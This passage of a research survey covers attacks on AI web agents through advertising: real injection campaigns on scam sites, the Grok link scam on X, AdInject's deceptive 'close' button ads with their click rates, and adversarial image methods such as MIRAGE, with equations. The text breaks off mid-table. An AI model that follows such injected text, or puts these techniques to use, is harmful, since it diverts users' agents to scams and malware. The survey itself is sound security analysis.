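Halving a picture's width and height typically replaces each block of four pixels with something close to their average. If an attacker has changed the brightness of the four by +8, −8, −8 and +8, the average change is zero and the alteration disappears. JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels, and describes each block as a mixture of patterns from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength *F* of each pattern to a multiple of some step *q*:

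*F*′ = *q* · round( *F* / *q* )

With a step of 20, a pattern of strength 125 becomes 120 and one of strength 7 becomes 0. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, which people notice least.

An ad server's changes to an image matter most for attacks that alter a picture imperceptibly to mislead a vision model. Researchers who feed the altered file directly to the model may overestimate how well the attack would work through an ad server. The attack may still work, because an attacker can design alterations that survive compression and can download their own ad from a live page to see how the server changed it.

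### Injections on live sites

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page with hidden text aimed at an AI ad reviewer. The page was a sales pitch for "military glasses" laid out as an article, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer planted 24 prompt injections telling the reviewer to approve the ad. Some were in zero-size type or positioned off the screen, others were in several languages, and a script assembled at least one after a delay so that early scans would miss it.

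The scammer could use all these concealment methods because they controlled the entire landing page. An advertiser who supplies only a picture and a link could do little of this inside the ad. Unit 42 describes the case as the first real-world AI ad review bypass, but knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. It does not name the platform the scammer targeted. The case is good evidence that scammers expect AI reviewers to read their pages, but only weak evidence that reviewers follow the instructions on them.

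Unit 42 also found pages that targeted shopping and payment agents. One had off-screen instructions to buy running shoes, and another was written to send agents to a payment page to make a donation. In each case the text was part of the site's own page. Of the intents that Unit 42 recorded, 9.5% were to get past AI content moderation and 28.6% were to make a model produce irrelevant output.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more campaigns, a payment scam and an imitation of a cryptocurrency platform. These attackers also ran whole sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article of the same title, they drew agents in by manipulating search rankings, so they did not need to buy ads.

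In April 2026, Google published a broader search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, self-promotion, or notes from site owners to AI systems. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

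Most of the people who wrote these injections seem to have controlled their own sites, though the archive also includes comments and forum posts. It has almost nothing from ad slots, because Common Crawl saves a page's code before any scripts run. Graf and colleagues examined over a million ad units in one snapshot of the archive and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders to be filled by auction. They found no text ads. Google's search therefore can't show whether injections are rare or common in exchange ads. It also missed most social media, as Google acknowledges.

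The security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint's researchers took this as a sign of organised tooling, though neither they nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

Scammers did use paid placement on X in 2025. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reports findings by Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio. X allowed only text, images and video in promoted posts, so scammers promoted videos with adult content and put a link in the small "From:" field underneath. They then replied to the post and asked Grok, X's AI assistant, where the video came from. Grok answered with the link, which then appeared in a post from an account that X trusted. Some of the links led to fake CAPTCHA tests and malware that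 steals information.

The scammers had bought an ad slot and could also post replies for free. Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts, and the accounts often kept posting for days before X suspended them. Tal said the promoted posts received between 100,000 and over 5 million impressions, according to Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*.

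The scammer was the user who asked Grok the question, so Grok did not disobey its user. The case is therefore a poor guide to whether the kettle banner could divert a shopper's agent, because the banner company doesn't write the shopper's request. It does show that a platform can enforce a rule in one field of an ad but not in another. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, Tal wrote that X did not scan for malicious links and that he could not understand how the videos had passed review.

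### Which payloads review would stop

Ad review is most likely to stop a fake warning or dialog box drawn in an image ad. Several platforms prohibit these ads, a person or a vision model can see the fake box, and the advertiser can't change the image after approval if the platform stores it. An experiment that relies on such an ad should explain how it would pass review, perhaps because the network reviews ads carelessly or because the ad uses code to draw the box after approval.

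Hidden text should also be fairly easy to catch in a text ad, because software can search a headline for invisible characters. It is harder to catch in an ad with code, which can add the text later. A visible sentence that gives orders to AI agents falls somewhere in between. It would look odd to a human reviewer, and a platform could train a model to flag it. But Google's rules on misleading design and evasion don't mention it, and the reviewing model might itself be vulnerable to those orders.

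Ordinary sales copy would pass ad review. A reviewer has no reason to object to a banner that offers a similar kettle at a lower price and invites shoppers to compare, even if an agent is more likely than a person to follow the link. A picture with imperceptible changes would also look normal to a reviewer, so recompression during delivery is probably a bigger obstacle to such a picture than review.

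Ad review is weakest on the landing page, where the advertiser can use cloaking, showing reviewers a different page from the one visitors see. An attacker could run a kettle ad that complies with every rule and put the prompt injection on the landing page. The ad only has to get a click, which takes the agent to a site the attacker fully controls.

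## Attacks with ordinary ad text

If the kettle advertiser can put its injection on the landing page, the ad only has to get the agent to click. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents click an ad made only of visible text and a button. It tested models from late 2024 and early 2025, so its click rates are not a guide to current agents.

### An ad that claims to be in the way

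Wang and colleagues let the attacker supply text, images and a link, but no code. They also assume the attacker doesn't know which agent will read the ad or what its user has asked for, and can't test versions of the ad on the agent. The same ad therefore has to work on every agent and every task.

They reasoned that an agent would click an ad if the click looked like a necessary step in its task. Their ad's headline announces a critical notice, and the text below it says that an advertisement is blocking content the task needs. The button is labeled as a close button but is actually the ad's link. On the kettle page, an agent that believed the notice would press the button to get back to the kettles and would land on the advertiser's site.

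The attacker does not need to know the user's request for this wording to work, because a pop-up can block almost any task. Like the fake cookie notice in an ad banner, the wording also exploits agents' need to dismiss notices before using a site.

In a second version, Wang and colleagues added guesses about the user's request. They gave GPT-4o a screenshot *S* and the accessibility tree *T* of the site's home page, with a prompt *P*₁ that asked for the ten most likely user tasks. A second prompt, *P*₂, asked the model to work those tasks into the ad. With *G* for the model and *Î* for the guessed tasks, the two steps are

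*Î* = *G*( *P*₁, *S*, *T* )

ad′ = *G*( *P*₂, ad, *Î* )

An advertiser could do this for any public site, since anyone can load its home page. The finished ad for a classified-ads site kept the original notice, added a few lines about searching the listings and contacting sellers, and then repeated the request to press the button.

### Click rates on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the agents on 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, with up to 30 steps each, and 43 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, with up to 15 steps each. Of the OSWorld tasks, 17 involved the browser itself, for example clearing its history, and 26 took place on web pages. The researchers ran every task three times and counted the attack as successful whenever the agent clicked the ad.

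The default ad was a pop-up covering about 8% of the screen. Clicking the pop-up was the only way to close it, and doing so left the agent on the same page. The table shows the share of runs in which each model clicked this ad.

| Model | VisualWebArena, tree only | VisualWebArena, tree and screenshot | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Marks | OSWorld browser tasks, screenshot only | OSWorld web tasks, screenshot only |
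|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 94% | 94% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 67% | 53% | 47% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 67% | 40% | 75% | 42% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22% | 24% |

UI-TARS is a small model trained to operate screens, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it stays on task better than the general-purpose models. That may be right, but the samples are small. With 17 and 26 tasks run three times each, its two rates correspond to 11 clicks in 51 runs and 19 in 78.

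On VisualWebArena, all three general-purpose models clicked more often when they had a screenshot as well as the tree. Perhaps the ad's claim that something is blocking the page is more convincing when the screenshot shows a box covering the page, since the tree shows the ad only as a few more lines of text.

The rates are per task, not per view. The pop-up stayed until the agent clicked it, so an agent that ignored it at one step might face it again at the next. An agent with an independent 10% chance of clicking at each step would click at least once in ten steps about 65% of the time. Repeated exposure hardly matters for GPT-4o, which clicked after one step on average in the runs with tree and screenshot. But when Claude 3.7 read pages through Set-of-Marks, its clicks came after 8.5 steps on average, so its 53% rate may reflect a fairly low chance of clicking on any one view. A real banner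 that the agent passes only once would get fewer clicks than the per-task rate suggests.

The ad did little harm to the agents' task performance in most settings. GPT-4o with tree and screenshot completed 46% of its tasks with the ad and 45% without it. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign that agents recover after clicking the ad, but in these tests the click did not take the agent anywhere, so it had nothing to recover from.

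### What made the ad work

Wang and colleagues tested two controls on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, giving the models both the tree and a screenshot. One was an ordinary coffee ad with a button inviting the reader to learn more. The other told the model to drop all previous instructions and press the button. Neither model clicked on either control. In the same setting, the obstacle ad had click rates of 94% and 67%, respectively. Two wordings taken from earlier research on pop-ups got more clicks than the controls but far fewer than the obstacle ad.

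The override command's failure suggests that these models had already learned to ignore text that looks like a textbook prompt injection. A false statement about the page was much more effective. A filter that searches for commands to ignore instructions would therefore have blocked only the ad that didn't work.

The coffee ad is weaker evidence. It shows that the agents didn't click on every ad they saw, but none of them was shopping for coffee. An ad for a cheaper kettle, shown to an agent shopping for one, might get a click rate well above 0% without any deception. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) put several kinds of ordinary ad on a copy of a news site and found that agents clicked banners only if the banners had button text or off-screen labels that software could read. Those agents also never scrolled more than two screens down. The coffee ad had readable text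 and a readable button but got no clicks, so readable text may be necessary for a click but not sufficient.

Adding guessed tasks to the obstacle ad raised the click rate in all four settings that Wang and colleagues tried. The gain was largest where the original ad had the lowest click rate. Claude 3.7's rate rose from 38% to 64% when it read only the tree, and from 67% to 77% when it also had a screenshot. GPT-4o's rate rose from 73% to 79% with only the tree and from 94% to 95% with both.

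It isn't clear that the guesses caused this result, though. The second prompt also asked for a strongly commanding tone and as much repetition of the original text as possible, and the resulting ad was longer and repeated the request to click. Separating these effects would require testing an equally long and insistent ad that mentioned tasks from the wrong site.

### Size and placement

Wang and colleagues varied the size of the pop-up for GPT-4o with Set-of-Marks. The agent clicked in 38% of runs when the pop-up covered 4% of the screen, and in 94% when it covered 8% or 12%. In a 1,280-by-720-pixel window, 8% is roughly the area of a 300-by-250 rectangle, a standard size for display ads, so the attack doesn't depend on an unusually large ad.

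Part of the drop at 4% may have occurred because the text was harder to read. The researchers shrank the text along with the rest of the ad, and halving an ad's area reduces the height of its letters by about 30%. With Set-of-Marks, the model has to read the ad's message from the image. A small ad with fewer words in larger type might have done better than 38%, so the result doesn't show that a site selling only small slots is safe.

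The same agent clicked a banner in 77% of runs and a sidebar ad in 81%. The sidebar figure is probably a little too high because it includes pages that had no sidebar and showed the pop-up instead.

The banner result is in some ways more striking than the 94% for the pop-up. The pop-up lay on top of the page and its button closed it, so an agent that pressed the button was acting on a more or less true notice. The banner had the same wording but presumably sat in the page's layout without covering anything. An agent that could see the whole page still treated the banner as blocking its way in about three runs out of four.

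*SusBench* (2025), a benchmark that adds deceptive designs to real websites, suggests one reason why agents using marked-up screenshots fall for banners. In one example, an ad on a coffee chain's site looks like a checkout button, with the label "Advertisement" in small type above it. Software drew a box around the button for the agent's model but left the label outside it, which may have made the ad look like one of the site's own controls.

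*SusBench* also has pop-up ads with a real close button that is hard to see. Most of the failures on these ads came from people and from agents that used only screenshots. Agents that also received the page's HTML elements did better, probably because the software marked the close button for them. Wang and colleagues' pop-up had only a fake close button. On a live site that also had a working one, some of their agents would presumably have chosen it.

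### Warning the agent

The easiest defence is to warn the agent. Wang and colleagues wrote three warnings for GPT-4o and put each one either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or alongside the user's request. Without a warning, the agent clicked in 94% of runs.

A general reminder to stay on task made no difference, whether it was in the system prompt or next to the user's request. An explicit instruction not to interact with advertisements barely lowered the rate, to 93%. The third warning added that the agent should not press the ad's close button, and quoted the button's label. This reduced the rate to 89% in the system prompt and to 57% next to the user's request.

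The agent kept clicking a box labeled as an ad even though it had been told not to interact with ads. The model may not have treated closing an ad as interacting with it, and a person given the same instruction might not either. If so, the warning failed because it was ambiguous, and an instruction to leave pop-ups alone might have worked better.

The 57% probably also overstates how well the third warning works, because that warning depends on knowing the attack in advance, and an advertiser could change the button's label in seconds.

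### How realistic the ad is

Wang and colleagues present their threat model as more realistic than those of earlier studies. It is more realistic in what the attacker can know and write, but not in how the ad is delivered. They used Chrome's debugging interface to run a script on each new page. The script built the ad inside the page's own document, and the ad's text then reached the agent in every form of observation.

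Exchange ads mostly sit in cross-origin frames, which some harnesses leave out of the tree. The tree-only rates of 73% for GPT-4o and 38% for Claude 3.7 therefore apply to native ads, or to harnesses that merge frames into the page. The screenshot-only results on OSWorld are more robust, because an ad looks the same in a screenshot whether or not it sits in a frame. In those tests, GPT-4o clicked in 80% to 95% of runs.

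A pop-up also needs more access than an ordinary ad slot gives, because a framed ad cannot draw outside its rectangle. The *Help Center Ad Gallery* from AdSpeed, an ad-serving company, tells customers who want a pop-up to use the script-based code instead of the iframe version. An advertiser can't run such a script unless the site agrees to it.

Some sites do agree to run pop-ups. *AdHere* (2023), a study of ads that break industry standards, lists them among the three most common violations on the million most popular sites. It also found 228 sites where Chrome had been blocking ads for more than three months because the owners had not fixed their violations. The pop-up is therefore a fair model of an ad on a badly run site. For a kettle shop that sells ordinary ad slots, the 77% figure for the banner is more suitable, although the banner was also part of the page's own document.

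The wording might also fail review, since Google's rules forbid close buttons that don't work. The button in the experiment closed the ad, but on a live site it would open the advertiser's page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they did not test the ad against any platform's moderation.

In other respects they made their attacker weaker than a real advertiser. Many slots accept ads with code, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* shows how that can help an attacker. A defence that compared the screenshot with the page's markup caught a fake cookie notice in a static Google banner, because the markup showed an advertisement frame at that spot. It missed the notice in an HTML5 banner, where the attacker had replaced the advertisement frame with one for a cookie notice.

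A real advertiser can also install Browser Use or pay for a commercial agent, copy a shop's page and try different wordings until one works. The advertiser wouldn't know which agent would visit the real page, but could test the ad on several popular ones first. The published ad had to be written without this kind of testing, so a patient advertiser could probably have found a more effective one for the same models.

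### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the same ads on 2026 models. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used the agent software from VisualWebArena to test eight models on nine imitation websites against several kinds of attack, including pop-ups and injected ads. An automated attacker had 100 attempts per site and revised its attacks based on earlier results.

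Huang and colleagues recorded how often the agent clicked the button or link in the injected content, a measure close to the one Wang and colleagues used. GPT-4o did so in 75% of attempts, and in 83% of those with a pop-up, so the older finding holds on different sites with different wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, did so almost as often, at 69%. The rate was much lower for two 2026 models, at 4.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Neither exceeded 5.4% on any type of injected web content, including ads.

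That is a large change in about a year, and it makes the 94% for GPT-4o a poor estimate for a current agent running on a leading model. However, the low rates come from attacks rewritten by a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. When Huang and colleagues switched off parts of the search in tests on another model, the share of clicks barely changed, which suggests that the search was better at getting an agent to finish a malicious task than at getting the first click. A more capable attacker might find wordings that work on the newer models.

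Less capable models remain easy to fool. The other four models that Huang and colleagues tested, from the Qwen and GLM families, pressed the injected button in 41% to 60% of attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher attack success rates against Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The pop-ups in that study look like everyday requests to prove you are human, sign in again or allow notifications. The paper cites *AdInject* for the idea that an attacker could show such pop-ups through an ad slot. Without a defence, the model ended up on the attacker's page in 93% of runs when it worked from screenshots alone, and in every run when it also had a list of the page's clickable elements.

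Zhang and colleagues tested three warnings written by other researchers, and again none helped. The agent carried out the attacker's request about as often with each warning as without it, or slightly more often. Pop-ups that they had refined against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two 2026 models, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. These averages include only pop-ups that had already succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B.

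The attacker in these tests knew the user's task, which Wang and colleagues had ruled out. Each pop-up also appeared over a picture of a website rather than a working copy, so the agent had little to click except the pop-up's button. On the kettle page, it could have ignored the pop-up and continued shopping.

This difference in set-up may explain much of the gap between the two 2026 studies. Both tested a model from the Qwen3-VL family, though perhaps not the same size. On Huang and colleagues' working sites, the model pressed the injected button in 41% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups led it to the attacker's page more than twice as often.

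## Attacks with altered images, and what the attacker must know

An attacker could use Wang and colleagues' pop-up without knowing anything about the agent, because any language model behind a web agent can read English. An advertiser can also hide an attack in an ordinary-looking picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker has to tailor these changes to the way a particular model processes the picture, because they have no meaning that every model would recognise. This requires much more knowledge of the agent.

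### Knowledge of the model and the situation

An attacker can have one of four levels of knowledge about the model. The kettle advertiser might know nothing about it. The advertiser might use the agent as a customer and see how it reacts to test ads. The advertiser might have a similar open model and build an attack on that, hoping the attack transfers to the real one. Or the advertiser might have the real model's weights, which would make it a white-box attacker.

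The attacker may also need to know the user's task, the page layout and the screenshot resolution. The model processes the request and the whole screenshot together, so a pixel pattern that works for one request on one page may fail with a different request or on a different page.

Any paying customer of a commercial agent has the second level of model knowledge, which may be enough for visible tricks. In *Magnetic Ads*, a student project at the University of Washington, Navot drew ads with fake buttons and showed them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open model. For each model, Navot needed fewer than five queries to find an ad that fooled the model all three times it was asked where to click to get a deal.

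Trial and error is much less useful for invisible changes. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers, and seeing whether an agent clicks gives almost no hint about which to change. Attackers therefore tend to calculate the changes on open models and use the commercial product only to check the result. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered pictures on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one example, all three models described a picture of a panda as a dog. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) assumes a seller with similar abilities, who calculates changes to a product photo using open image models, rewords the description without adding false information, and sees only the agent's final responses.

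### What ad targeting reveals

An attacker learns mainly about the agent's situation from ad targeting. If the agent is viewing a shop's search results, the page address in a bid request may contain the search term, such as "kettle". Navot adds that advertisers typically know which device the visitor is using when they decide whether to bid. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers could aim ads at the kinds of people most likely to use agents.

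None of this gives the attacker the exact request, such as the £40 limit on the kettle, or the agent's earlier steps. The device is also only a rough guide to resolution, because an agent may set its own browser window size and shrink the screenshot before the model receives it. If a company runs many identical browsers for its customers, their window size would be easier to predict, since an attacker could subscribe and find out what it is.

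The auction also ends too quickly for the attacker to make a new picture from this information, since the attacks described below take between a minute and many hours to compute. An advertiser would have to prepare pictures in advance and use targeting to choose among them. A marketplace seller usually can't choose among pictures this way, because every visitor sees the same product photo.

### How to alter a picture with gradients

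Suppose the kettle advertiser has the agent's model and wants the agent to click its banner, which is item 15 on the page. It starts with a normal picture and a target output *y*, the command to click item 15. It then looks for a set of pixel changes δ, all of them inside the banner, that makes the model likely to produce *y*. It measures its progress with a loss:

*L*(δ) = − Σᵢ log *P*( *y*ᵢ | *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *x* + δ )

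Here *q* is the text the model receives, including the user's request, *x* is the screenshot, and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the target. The loss is low when the model gives every target token a high probability. For a two-token target, the loss is 1.39 if each token has a probability of 50%, and 0.02 if each has 99%.

In each round, the attacker's software runs the model on the altered screenshot and calculates the loss. It then works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, ∇*L*, which shows for every colour value in the banner whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. It moves each value by a small step α in the better direction and cuts back any total change larger than a limit ε:

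δ ← clip( δ − α · sign(∇*L*), −ε, ε )

A common limit on the change to each pixel value is 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Each change has little effect by itself, but thousands of them can shift the model's output in the same direction.

A higher limit makes the attack stronger but easier to see. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* tested the same attack on shopping tasks, and the average success rate rose from 73.2% with a limit of 8 to 93.8% with 16 and 98.9% with 32.

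Knowing the agent's harness also helps the attacker. A model may write several sentences of reasoning before its command, but the harness keeps only the command. When the same study's attack targeted only that part of the reply, its average success rate rose from 70.4% to 91.9%. An attacker who has the model but not the harness code would have to guess which part the harness keeps.

### A seller's product photo

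Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested this kind of attack with a seller as the attacker. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks for the VisualWebArena sites, which include a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. In the image attacks, the seller could change only one photo, and could shift each colour value in it by at most 16 out of 256. The photo took up less than 5% of the pixels the agent received. The seller's goals included getting the agent to add the item to the basket or to believe a false price.

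The success rate depended on how the agent processed pictures. Some of the agents used a small open model, called a captioner, to write a description of each picture for the main model. Wu and colleagues assumed that the seller had the captioner's weights, and altered the photo so that the captioner would write the seller's message. The captioner did so 92% of the time. An agent running on GPT-4o then carried out the seller's goal in 31% of tasks, and one running on the older GPT-4V did so in 67%.

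The captioner processes each photo separately, so the seller doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the page. This vulnerability exists because the developer added an open captioner to a closed model. An agent without one would be harder for a seller to attack.

For that case, Wu and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, an open model that measures how well a picture matches text. They altered the photo so that CLIP matched it with a false description instead of the true one, hoping that the change would also mislead GPT-4o. When GPT-4o captioned each photo separately, 38% of its captions supported the seller's goal, and the agent achieved that goal in 19% of tasks. When GPT-4o saw the photo only as part of a screenshot, the agent achieved the goal in 10% of tasks.

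By comparison, a seller who wrote an injection into the listing's text succeeded against GPT-4o in 40% of tasks. The altered photo is harder for a platform to detect, but it was less effective against these agents than text injected through the text box that every seller already has.

Wu and colleagues looked into why the screenshot made the attack so much weaker. They placed one altered picture and three normal ones on a blank background and asked a model to choose the first picture that matched the false description. It chose the altered one 29% of the time when the pictures were small relative to the screenshot and 55% when they were large. Adding text that described the original pictures reduced these rates to 13% and 38%. Every photo on the kettle page has a title and description, so the lower figures are more relevant.

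These rates also apply only when the agent sees the photo. The researchers started each agent on the page where the photo appeared, and used only tasks that an agent had completed without an attack. A real seller would first have to get the agent to view the listing.

### Magnetic ads

Navot moved the attack from product photos to advertisements, aiming to make the agent click on the ad. Some agents use a separate model to find buttons in a screenshot, and Navot attacked a very small one, YOLO version 8 Nano. Navot trained it on about 60 screenshots from Amazon, Best Buy and Slickdeals to find the search bar and three kinds of shopping button.

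When only an ad on the page was altered, the detector placed all four elements inside the ad. A slightly visible version took under a minute to make on a laptop. In another version, the changes were at most about 5% of the brightness range and were very hard to notice on a textured picture. The altered ad also worked on other pages and in other positions. It could contain several false buttons, so the attacker did not need to know exactly which button the agent would look for.

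The ad stopped working when the resolution changed or when the detector's image processing changed slightly. Navot expects the method to work on larger models but lacked the computing power to test this. The detector could recognize only four objects and did not process user requests, so the project clearly demonstrates the method but is weak evidence about modern agents.

### MIRAGE

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) attacked complete agents from a limited area of the page. Their attacker is a merchant or advertiser on an honest site who can replace the picture in an ad slot, sponsored card or widget, but can't change the page's markup, the site's own buttons or the agent's instructions. The attacker also has the model's weights. Dai and colleagues argue that this is realistic for open models, which many people run on their own machines to save money.

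The attack uses a mask, *M*, which is 1 for pixels inside the attacker's area and 0 elsewhere. With *x* for the clean screenshot and *p* for the attacker's picture, the agent sees

*x̂* = *x* · (1 − *M*) + *p* · *M*

The software calculates the loss on the whole of *x̂* but can change only *p*. It does this in two ways at once.

The first uses a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture, adds a moderate amount of noise, and lets the diffusion model remove it over the last 30 of its 100 steps. At each step, the software adjusts the picture slightly to lower the loss. A second term, which Dai and colleagues call curvature loss, favors unusual paths through the noise removal, because the search otherwise tends to get stuck. The process can run up to five times. Much of the original picture survives the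 noise, so the result still looks like a normal advertisement, but the diffusion model can redraw details more freely than a strict pixel limit would allow.

The software also adds small pixel changes of the kind described earlier, with a limit of 16 out of 255. It restricts them to the darkest 30% of the picture's pixels, where people are less likely to notice them. If *p*₀ is the diffusion model's picture and *D* marks the dark pixels, the finished picture is

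*p* = *p*₀ + *D* · δ

Against an agent running on LLaVA-1.6, an open model, the pixel changes alone worked in 73.6% of tasks and the full attack worked in 95.7%. Allowing pixel changes across the whole picture raised the rate to 97.4% but made the changes easier to see.

In a visibility test, 30 people saw pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from an older attack, and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons, according to the paper's table (its text gives 8). Several of the older attacks pasted text over the page, though, so MIRAGE only had to look less suspicious than those. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their changes can be noticeable on a plain, light background.

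### MIRAGE's results with full knowledge

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on 137 real websites. In each task tested, the correct next step was to click or select something. They chose an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an ad slot, which is about a tenth of a 1,280-by-720 screenshot.

Google's Gemini generated a candidate action for each screenshot and user request that would benefit a dishonest advertiser, and people checked the candidates. When the user wanted to add *The Wire* to a watchlist, for example, the attacker's goal was to get the agent to click a button in an ad that offered places to watch the show.

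Most of the tests used SeeAct, an agent whose model first describes the next action in words and then matches the description to an element on the page. MIRAGE hijacked both stages in 70.2% of tasks with Llama 3.2, 90.4% with LLaVA-1.6, 95.6% with Qwen2.5-VL and 97.2% with Phi-4. With Llama, the attack usually produced the intended description (95.0%) but often failed to control the click at the second stage. MIRAGE also succeeded in 98.5% of tasks against Browser Use running inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with Qwen2.5-VL as the model.

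These rates are higher than those of the older attacks in the same tests, and they show that an attacker can control these models without a large part of the screen. But the attacker in these tests has unusually detailed knowledge. The algorithm's inputs include the model, the user's request and the clean screenshot. It makes a separate picture for each task, checking repeatedly until the agent gives the desired answer. The tests then use the same request and screenshot.

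Dai and colleagues present their threat model as constrained. It does limit the attacker to one small rectangle, but it assumes the attacker knows a great deal. The 70% to 97% figures give the chance of finding a picture that works when the attacker already knows what the user will ask and what the agent will see. An advertiser who has to submit the picture days earlier would do worse, and the experiments don't measure how much worse.

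Preparing for every possibility would take a long time, because each picture took about an hour to make. The kettle advertiser would need 1,000 pictures to cover 20 wordings of the request, ten versions of the page and five resolutions. Making them one at a time would take about six weeks, and the advertiser would then have to get them all through ad review. By that time, the shop might have changed its prices or its layout.

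Dai and colleagues used screenshots of a single resolution in their main tests, and they report, without giving figures, that the attack is weaker at other resolutions. They suggest randomly resizing and cropping the screenshot while calculating each altered picture, so that the picture works at many sizes. This is plausible, because researchers have already made pictures that still work after other changes.

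### Pictures that work on unfamiliar pages

Aichberger and colleagues tested what happens when the screen changes. They used a patch covering about one-seventh of the screen to attack agents that operate a Windows computer. The patch was part of the desktop background in one setting and a picture in a social media post in the other. The attacker wanted the agent to open a particular website or run a command that would overload the computer's memory.

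A patch designed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It also worked on 57% to 100% of new requests when the model's random variation was switched off, but it never worked on new screenshots. This is the most direct evidence that a high success rate on a familiar screen may be no guide to the rate on an unfamiliar one. It also suggests that knowing the exact screenshot may be more valuable to an attacker than knowing the exact request.

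Aichberger and colleagues then designed patches to work on 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once. This took up to 28,000 rounds of calculation, compared with up to 3,000 for a single pair. The new patches worked every time on requests and screenshots not used in the design, and 75% to 90% of the time at the highest random variation tested. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore use more computing to make up for not knowing the exact request or screenshot.

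The unfamiliar screens were quite similar to the familiar ones. The patch stayed in the centre of the desktop, and the post always appeared first in the feed. A seller's photo, however, can appear anywhere in the search results, and the listings around it change from one search to the next.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* dealt with this problem by moving the attacker's photo to a different slot among different products at each step of the calculation, and updating the label that the agent would use to click it. The attacker knew the model, the harness and the general design of the site, but not the exact request or the arrangement of the page. The tests covered 13 public websites and the shopping site from VisualWebArena. On the public sites, the researchers swapped the photo inside their own browser, so no customers saw it.

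With SeeAct, rearranging the page lowered the attack's success rate by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on home-service sites, which often had smaller photos. In a stricter test on shopping pages, with new neighbouring items and three changes of position, the average success rate was 80.0%. Rewording the request lowered the average success rate from 94.1% to 89.8%.

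The same study tested an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' method on SeeAct. The attack produced the click the attacker wanted in 14.5% of tasks on familiar pages. When the page arrangement changed, it succeeded in at most 5.5% of tasks for any model and type of site.

The attacker's goal in these tests was easier than MIRAGE's because the agent was already choosing among similar listings, and the attacker only needed it to choose a different one. When the attacker's listing was irrelevant to the request, the agent picked it in 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. Influencing a choice among similar listings may be enough for the kettle seller, who wants to beat other kettles, but it would not help someone who wanted the agent to post the user's card number.

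Some recent work still assumes that the altered image has a fixed position on the page. In *AgentHijack* (2026), the attacker writes the web page, puts the image at a set place on it, and designs the image for the same model used in the test.

The table compares what the attacks require.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the request | Knowledge of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, with a captioner | Full access to the captioner | The kind of task | None beyond the seller's own photo |
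| Wu and colleagues, without a captioner | Similar open models | The kind of task | None beyond the seller's own photo |
| Navot, invisible changes | Full access | Which buttons the agent might want | Resolution |
| Dai and colleagues | Full access | Exact | Exact screenshot |
| Aichberger and colleagues, many screens | Full access | Examples of likely requests | Position of the patch and examples of similar screens |
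| *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* | Full access, including the harness | Typical requests | General layout |

### When the agent runs on a different model

Extra computing has so far done little to make up for a lack of access to the model. Aichberger and colleagues designed one patch to work on three versions of Llama 3.2, and it worked on all three but failed on a fourth version from the same family. The October 2026 photo attack had success rates of 81.2% to 93.5% on close relatives of the models it had used, but only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. *MissClick* (2026) reports targeted transfer rates of 3.4% and 8.7% between two models that locate items on a screen.

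MIRAGE also became much less effective when Dai and colleagues made pictures on one model and showed them to agents running on another, including two commercial models. They also tested two kinds of visible text in the same area of the page. One only stated the attacker's request, and the other told the agent to ignore its earlier context. The table shows how often each attack hijacked both stages of SeeAct.

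| Model behind the agent | MIRAGE, made on a different model | Plain request in text | Text telling the agent to ignore its context |
|---|---|---|---|
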